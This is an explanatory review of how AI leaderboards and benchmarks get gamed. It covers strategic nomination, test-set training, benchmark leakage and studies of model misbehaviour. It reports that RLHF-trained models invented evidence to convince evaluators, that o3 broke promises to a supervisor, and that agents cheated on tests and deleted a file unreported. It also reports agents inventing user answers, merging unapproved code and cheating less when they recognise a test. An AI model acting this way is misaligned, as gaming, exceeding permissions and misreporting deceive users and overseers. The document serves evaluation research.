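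Suppose model A wins 50% of its comparisons on average against ten opponents and model B wins 55%. Now add five copies of a model that A beats 80% of the time and B only 60%. A's average rises to 60% and B's to about 57%, so A moves ahead although neither model has changed.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's rank rises when copies of another model are added to the leaderboard, a tactic they call strategic nomination. They used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they searched for the other model whose copies would raise its rank the most, and added up to ten copies. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most were between one and seven, and the average was under three.

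For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues never tried submitting copies to a live leaderboard, where the method would probably work less well. They gave each copy the same votes as the original, so any lucky results were repeated up to ten times. Real copies would collect new votes, and some of the luck would cancel out. A larger leaderboard needs proportionally more manipulation, and Arena's Text leaderboard has more than 50 times as many votes as their dataset. The operator would also have to accept the copies.

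Which models are on a leaderboard affects how the others rank, even if nobody is trying to exploit this. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, other models moved by up to four places relative to each other. They also removed the same number of votes at random, which accounted for some of these shifts but not all. A company with many models on the list may therefore change how its rivals rank against each other without intending to.

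Fleisig and colleagues also studied manipulation through dishonest votes or a one-sided choice of prompts. With extra votes equal to about a tenth of the dataset, dishonest voting raised models by up to 20 places and one-sided prompts by up to 15. Unlike nomination, these methods don't require the operator's cooperation, but a sudden cluster of similar votes or prompts might expose them.

One proposed defence against nomination gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This reduced the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8 but barely changed the average rise, which went from 2.7 places to 2.8.

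### How many datasets a developer must train on to come first

Developers can game benchmarks with fixed questions in a different way, by training on the test set. Many of these benchmarks combine dozens of datasets, so one way to measure how well they resist this is to count the datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate first.

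The researchers used published results for 22 models on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They calculated how many datasets each model would need under four ways of combining the results. The table gives the median across models.

| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
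| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of datasets in each head-to-head comparison | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An average score is easy to raise because a large gain on one dataset can make up for small deficits on many others. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 10 percentage points across 57 subjects, a total of 570 points. Training that lifts 12 of its weakest subjects from 50% to 100% adds 600 points, enough to take the lead. Average win rate depends only on how many rivals the model beats on each dataset, so a large gain helps no more than a small one that passes the same rivals.

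A strong model needs to cheat on far fewer datasets than the median model to take first place, so developers already near the top are best placed to do it. On MMLU, 14% of the models could have come first by training on five subjects or fewer if the leaderboard ranked models by average score, compared with 5% if it ranked them by average win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, where thousands of models compete, the share was about 1% or less under every ranking rule.

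These counts are based on the assumption that training on a dataset produces a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks, so a developer would probably need more datasets than the table shows. Gordienko and colleagues measured how exposed the benchmarks are, not whether any of the models had been trained on them. They also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets can be extremely hard to compute under average win rate, but this offers little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both benchmarks with ordinary software.

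Average win rate is the rule that best resists training on the test set, but it is vulnerable to strategic nomination because, if there are no ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count. HELM's operators used average win rate at first but chose average scores for their main ranking of capabilities in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were on the list. An operator that decides which models to include can prevent strategic nomination, so it has more reason to use win rates. If anyone can submit models, the operator has to weigh the risk of strategic nomination against the risk of training on the test set.

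## Experiments on whether training to win makes models less honest

Training a model to win changes what it tells its users, and could make it less honest if the voters or programs that judge its answers reward false ones. Entering copies of a model, or releasing the luckiest of ten variants, changes only the ranking. Each experiment on this question tests one part of the process, such as what voters reward or what a model learns when its reward depends on votes. None of them varies a public leaderboard to see how developers respond, so they can show what kind of model a developer would get by training for rank, but not how many developers do this.

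### What voters reward besides correct answers

LMSYS measured how style influences votes when it built a style-adjusted version of the Arena ranking in 2024. The ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation predicts each vote only from which two models competed. LMSYS added the differences between the two answers in length and formatting, to estimate how much each feature helps when the models are equally strong. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 Arena also analysed tone and found that voters favour a positive one.

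People can prefer long or cheerful answers without preferring false ones. A longer answer often contains more of what the user needed, and adjusting for length may remove some of that advantage along with the padding. Style becomes a problem for honesty when people judge answers by it instead of checking them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. Sycophantic answers tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025 because of this fault.

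### Models that learned to convince their evaluators

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training on people's approval would teach a model to exploit these habits without anyone intending it. In earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive people or planted the behaviour in the training data. In the ordinary method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

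The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on Arena's votes and another with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to build a reward model for this task, so they rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually written only two or three simple tests.

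Wen and colleagues then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and training reward | Rise in share of answers approved | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
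| Passage questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers themselves became more convincing. On the passage questions, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests.

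Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a voting leaderboard, because one of the rewards came from Arena votes. But the tasks were unusually hard to check. Evaluators had three minutes for a long passage and misjudged two in five answers even before the training. Invented evidence would be less effective on questions whose answers users can look up. Both models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

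The experiment measured how misleading the answers were, which is slightly different from honesty, because Wen and colleagues could not establish whether the models had reason to think their answers false. They also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had caught deliberately planted faults almost perfectly in earlier work, but on these models it did no better than chance, so a developer could not rely on it to find the problem before release.

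### Training to win customers, votes and attention

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged one answer at a time, whereas Arena's voters compare two. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on pairwise comparisons. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom read two messages and chose one.

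El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with two methods, using 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The simpler method taught the model to write more like whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the audience would say about both. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims. The table gives the results of the second method.

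| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained self | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

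Five of the six rows show more falsehoods along with more wins, and the sixth shows the opposite. The paper's best-known figures are relative changes, which make small numbers look large. Qwen's 189% rise in false social media posts is substantial, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, but its 40% rise in misleading sales pitches is from about 9 to 13. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

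El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. The models again won more often, and both misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased by nearly a fifth on average. But false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. The damage therefore depends on who is judging, which suggests that two voting leaderboards with different users could push a developer's models towards different behaviour.

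To test whether the simulated audience resembled real people, El and Zou showed human participants 925 pairs of sales pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People chose the trained version's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason. Real customers can also check a claim or remember that a product disappointed them, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might discourage fabrication.

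The experiment would have been stronger with a third version of each model, trained on messages picked at random. That would have shown how much of the effect came from training on winning messages and how much came from extra training on a model's own writing.

### Rewarding a model for knowing how sure it is

Developers can avoid relying on an audience's judgment when a problem has a checkable answer. The usual right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, though, which is the flaw that the penalty rule corrects in benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward used in training. Their model gives an answer and a confidence, $q$, between 0 and 1, and receives

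$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is largest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gains from finding the answer most likely to be right.

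Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. Its expected reward is −0.45 if it claims to be 90% sure and 0.04 if it admits to 20%. The usual reward would average 0.2 in both cases. A harsher penalty can backfire. With a logarithmic penalty, the same model would expect −0.30 for an honest answer, but could get zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary right-or-wrong training made models' calibration worse, so their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. The new reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on the kind of question used in training and on other kinds. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, accuracy and honest confidence did not compete much for the developer's effort here.

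A leaderboard that counts only right answers would neither reward this improvement nor give developers much reason to avoid it, though, because a better-calibrated model would get the same score as an overconfident one. It would discourage abstaining more than stating confidence alongside an answer, because abstaining lowers a right-or-wrong score.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. A grader is the program or model that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves identically to one that follows its developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

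Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership by changing its beliefs about what each preferred. They generated thousands of fictitious memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the leadership wanted the opposite, and trained a copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever the documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

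They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The first tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the versions differed much less. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority in the documents.

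Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the model promised and then used the tool.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

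Believing that its grader wanted the task finished made little difference to the late version, which had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. The opposite belief made it keep its promise. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, had similar results. A grader that rewards honesty seems to produce honest behaviour, which could encourage developers, but a model that is honest because it expects its honesty to be scored may stop being honest when it doesn't expect that.

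The method passed a check on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In one comparison of coding style, that training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The method was less reliable on a model trained to favour users, which still shifted slightly towards the grader's preference on three of four sets of tasks.

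The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions tested had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. Training on fictitious documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides more evidence that reinforcement learning plays a part. It tests 13 models on tasks where they can take shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning than the related DeepSeek-V3, cheated much more often. Rates across all 13 models ranged from 0%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 13.9%, so the outcome also depends on how a developer trains its models.

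The grader in these experiments belongs to the developer and a leaderboard's scoring program belongs to its operator, but a model that has learned to satisfy graders would presumably try to satisfy both. It might then cheat on a benchmark even if its developer had never trained for it or cared how the model ranked.

### How often agents cheat on tests

Agents cheat on benchmarks, and this can greatly raise their scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Some models' scores were up to five times as high as they should have been.

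Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, while this study found it in 37.1% of passes. An operator who checks less thoroughly may therefore reward cheating without knowing it. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under at least one of the warnings.

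Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed did the same. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A score that depends only on passing visible tests can encourage cheating even without further training, because agents respond to the rule and to each other's success.

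More recent results look better for some developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one scenario it describes, an agent that had to free up storage space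 deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

These results suggest that a developer does not have to accept cheating to reach the top. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for second place on LiveBench, and both cheated rarely. Gemini 4 Neon, which came first, cheated ten times as often as Astra but far less often than several weaker models.

Gray Swan compared different developers' models at about the same time, so its figures do not show how much any one developer improved. OpenAI may have improved quickly. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested on the same setup. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

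A low rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an early experiment with a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 can also recognise a safety test without a hint, it will cheat less on that test than in ordinary work.

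The same experiment also produced dishonest reports. In some runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating, the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed from those in the code in ways that mattered. The descriptions were so plausible that the grader at first appeared to be wrong. The work took only a couple of days and the post describes it as very tentative, but it shows why a test for cheating has to examine an agent's actions as well as its reports.

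### Overstated success in real work

Tests give agents an unusual number of chances to cheat, so the cheating rates they produce don't carry over directly to ordinary use. To study ordinary use, researchers reviewed 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and some from their own work. They looked for overselling, meaning telling users that work was more complete or better tested than the session record supported. A language model judged each session, and a second model tried to refute every case the first rated severe.

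Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In 1.9%, an agent seriously weakened the checks on its work without permission, for example by merging code that nobody had approved. One agent tried to ask its user 16 questions about a project, received an empty reply to each because the tool for asking them was broken, and invented the answers. It then saved them in a file as the user's decisions. The user found out only after wondering why no questions had appeared.

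No leaderboard was scoring these sessions, so the agents can't have oversold their work to gain rank. They may have learned the habit in training that rewarded apparent success, as the experiments with graders suggest, or they may have lost track of what they had done. The sessions don't provide enough evidence to tell which. They also can't show whether newer models oversell less, because each model appeared in a different, non-random set of sessions.

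*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a better idea of how far agents go to hide such behaviour. It collects 44 incidents, from the compilers' own tests, developers' reports and two anonymous companies, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. The list can't show how common such incidents are, because the compilers included only the most interesting cases from their own tests and otherwise relied mostly on what developers had made public. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

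## Score histories, published results and interviews

Researchers have studied how developers respond to leaderboards by following years of Arena scores, rewriting familiar test questions, comparing the benchmarks that companies publish with those they don't, and interviewing people who use benchmarks at work. If developers react to leaderboards as law schools reacted to *U.S. News*, this evidence should show them growing more alike, at least in the abilities that leaderboards measure.

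### Why a shared ranking can produce similar or different models

Raman and colleagues study a game in which each developer divides its spending among several abilities, such as coding and writing, and tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can. Developer $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c(x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers, $\theta_{ik}$ is developer $i$'s ability in category $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that category in the ranking. The function $\sigma$ converts a lead into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and $c(x_i)$ is developer $i$'s total cost.

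Two developers that turn money into ability in the same way can settle on identical strengths, because they face the same rewards. Raman and colleagues work out an example in which coding and writing count equally, but one developer is four times as effective at improving coding and the other is four times as effective at improving writing. A unit of effort is worthwhile only if it adds at least 1/18 to a developer's win rate. Each developer works only on its better ability, and stops when the gain from further effort falls to 1/18 per unit. Effort on the other ability would at first add only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer starts on it.

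In a second example, however, two developers spend their money on quite different things and still build models with almost the same strengths, because both aim for the ability that counts for 65% of the ranking. The theory therefore allows for similar or different models, depending on the ranking's weights and on how much developers' talents differ.

### Two and a half years of Arena scores

Raman and colleagues collected Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. They focused on eight categories that Arena had scored throughout that period, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following.

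The researchers first asked whether developers improve most in the categories where they are behind. Each time a new model became its developer's highest-rated, they compared how far the old model had trailed the best rival in each category with how much the new one improved there. The analysis covers 106 such releases by 12 developers and adjusts for each developer's usual progress in a category and for the category's general trend. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. A developer that trailed by 30 points in mathematics and 20 in coding should therefore gain about 4.8 points more in mathematics, other things being equal. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

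This suggests that developers study the leaderboard and fix their weak spots, but there are other possible explanations. A model that was unlucky with voters looks weaker than it is, so its successor's improvement looks larger than it is. Raman and colleagues measured this effect by splitting 116,257 Arena votes into random halves, and found that it could account for only about 1 of the 4.8 points. They did not rule out a similar effect in the models themselves. If a model really is weak at mathematics by its developer's standards, the developer's next model will probably be closer to those standards even if nobody prioritised mathematics.

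A further check by Raman and colleagues counts against the idea that developers chase the leader. The gap between a developer's old model and a rival's can be large because the old model was poor or because the rival's was very good. When Raman and colleagues separated the two, they found that developers improved more when their own old model was weaker, but not when the rival's was stronger. A company reacting to its place in the ranking should have responded to both.

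They also found that the top of the list became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. A growing list would produce some of this crowding by itself, since the tenth-best of 400 models is usually closer to the best than the tenth-best of 100. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers that users relied on also rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

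Developers with similar scores can have different strengths. Raman and colleagues took the category scores of each developer's highest-rated model and subtracted the model's overall strength and the average for each category, leaving only the developer's relative strengths and weaknesses. On this measure, two developers were on average about as alike as if the scores had been shuffled at random. Some differences lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing. The differences grew at first but shrank later in the period, and that shrinking is the clearest sign of convergence in these data.

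The subtraction also removes whatever the developers have in common. If they had all moved effort from writing to coding at once, their relative strengths would have stayed the same, and Arena's scores, which only compare models with one another, would not have shown the shift. The data can show whether developers differ from each other, but not whether the whole field has moved towards what leaderboards measure. Raman and colleagues warn that they have not shown that evaluation caused any of these patterns, because competition and model development influence each other.

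### Whether newer models know more or have practised more

Comparing older and newer models can reveal a shift that all developers make together. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models with published parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. They chose that date because developers' technical reports then began to describe new training practices. Some developers, including those of Qwen and OLMo, were mixing question-and-answer examples into pretraining. Google, for Gemma, and Meta, for Llama 3, had chosen their pretraining data partly by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

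At equal computing power, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same practice material, either multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or worked mathematics problems, and the newer models' lead disappeared. They also recreated the lead using only older models. Those trained on the practice material scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without that training.

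Researchers changed the format of the questions to find out what the newer models had learned. In the completion format, the grader doesn't show the model a list of options and checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation.

| Benchmark | Format | Newer models' lead at equal computing power |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice (usual) | 7 points |
| MMLU | Completion | None |
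| ARC (school science) | Completion (usual) | None |
| ARC | Multiple choice | 12 points |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | Completion (usual) | None |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 11 points |

The newer models' lead depended on the question format, so most of it can't have come from memorising particular questions or knowing more facts. They had become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Adjusting for practice reduced the field's apparent progress per unit of computing power since November 2023 to about a sixth of the unadjusted figure.

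This is good evidence that many developers made the same change within a short period, which the Arena data could not have shown. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards were the reason. Training on question answering makes a chatbot more useful, so developers might have added it anyway. Choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores is a more direct response to benchmarks, but a developer might do that only because it has no better measure of quality. The comparison also leaves out the lower cost of running some newer models, which matched much larger old ones.

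### What happens when researchers rewrite the test

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) points out that a model may do well on a coding benchmark because it is good at software engineering, because its training suited the benchmark's format, because the answers leaked, or for all these reasons. Researchers try to separate the causes by writing new or altered versions of the questions.

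*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K and an influential early example of such a test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

Leaked questions can raise scores without changing the ranking if all models benefit equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this with 47 public models from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. They ranked the models on the original questions from four benchmarks and again on paraphrases of those questions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than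 three places. The method can detect cheating. A model that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the paraphrases.

Their result is compatible with the result on practice. A model trained on multiple-choice questions does just as well when they are paraphrased, so this method can't detect training on the test task. The result is also weak evidence about current systems, since the models date from 2024 or earlier.

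*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) presents evidence that leaks have become worse in some recent models. It examines four base models, which have had only pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other test questions they had not been shown, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question as wrong.

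| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's fall from first place to last doesn't mean that it is the weakest of the four, because the new score gives it nothing for recited questions that it might have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions and earned 17.2 points from the other 19.9%, so it answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 91% on the full test. Either the model is good at arithmetic, or it had also memorised questions that it did not recite. The recitations prove that the test got into the training data, but they don't show whether anyone put it there on purpose or how much the leak raised the score.

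For coding agents, the researchers used 89 programming tasks that another team had altered slightly, for instance by requiring file names in lower case. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag lowered scores by about 21 points even for models that had not trained on it, so they had to subtract that amount before they could detect any leak. Without such a model for comparison, a drop of 13 or 16 points is difficult to interpret.

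Terminal-Bench, a test of agents, uses hidden grading programs that check some rules the instructions never mention. While solving the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on only 1. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A model could learn typical ranges from a music textbook, so not every match proves a leak, but general knowledge is less likely to explain such a large increase between two versions.

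Leading American models may have seen test questions too. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to fill in a missing wrong option in multiple-choice questions. All three succeeded more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. A model can rarely deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so success suggests it has memorised the question, though some questions follow patterns that make guessing easier.

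These studies support the prediction that some developers' models would score higher on public benchmarks than on fresh questions. They also show large differences between developers. Two of the four base models reproduced few questions and kept nearly all of their scores, so a developer can compete without leaked tests.

### Which results developers publish

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers supply most scores for leading models, in announcements and technical reports, and that independent checks follow weeks or months after launch. Certain benchmarks become customary. SWE-bench Verified, for example, became a standard part of launches, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A developer that left out a customary score might seem to be hiding something, so even companies sceptical of a benchmark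 have a reason to run it.

If developers concentrated on the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look stronger on those than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score and once from benchmarks for which none had. The gap between the two estimates was only slightly larger than the gap between estimates from two random halves of the benchmarks.

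This counts against the idea that leading developers' capability scores come mostly from gaming, though it doesn't rule out gaming on particular tests. The study counted a benchmark as published if even one company had reported one result on it, so the published group probably includes many benchmarks that most developers ignored. The study also compares only measures of capability, so it can't show whether developers publish fewer results on honesty or safety. To test that, researchers would need to count each kind of score across many launches and find out which tests developers ran without publishing the results.

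### How benchmarks came to organise AI research

Researchers relied on shared tests long before today's chatbots. In the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a standard test for speech-to-text programs. It let researchers measure small improvements quickly and keep whatever raised the score, a practice known as hill climbing.

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue in their history *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that benchmarks gave AI research a clear definition of progress and helped it absorb new people quickly, but also discouraged work on anything except ever-larger deep learning models. *AI as a Sport* (2024), a history by Will Orr and Edward Kang, focuses more on competition, which it traces from a shared set of handwritten characters in the 1960s, through the government's common tasks, to the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve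 film recommendations.

Koch and Peterson describe a whole field adopting the same methods under pressure from funders and then from its own standards, which is close to what isomorphism predicts. But large models also spread because they worked, both on tests and outside them. History alone can't show how much more varied AI research would be without benchmark scores.

### What people who use benchmarks say

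Interviews can show how the pressure reaches individual researchers. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed language-processing specialists, who felt it through peer review. One called comparison with the top-ranked models a tradition. A participant also said reviewers had asked why a project did not use a larger model, which a university group could not afford to run.

Seven of the eight researchers said companies can train for a fixed benchmark, and five thought people could manipulate votes. All eight still preferred voting leaderboards to fixed tests, partly because they found a human preference easier to understand than a percentage on an exam. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all of them used rankings despite distrusting them. That seems too strong, because most had barely heard of these leaderboards and the paper's own tally records this combination of use and distrust in only six.

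Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, products or policy. In academic research, a better score was often enough to count as success. One interviewee said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, and a doctoral student said that people run the well-known tests "because everyone uses them". The first is an example of pressure from those who control publication and the second is closer to imitation, so the interviews illustrate at least two of the three routes to isomorphism.

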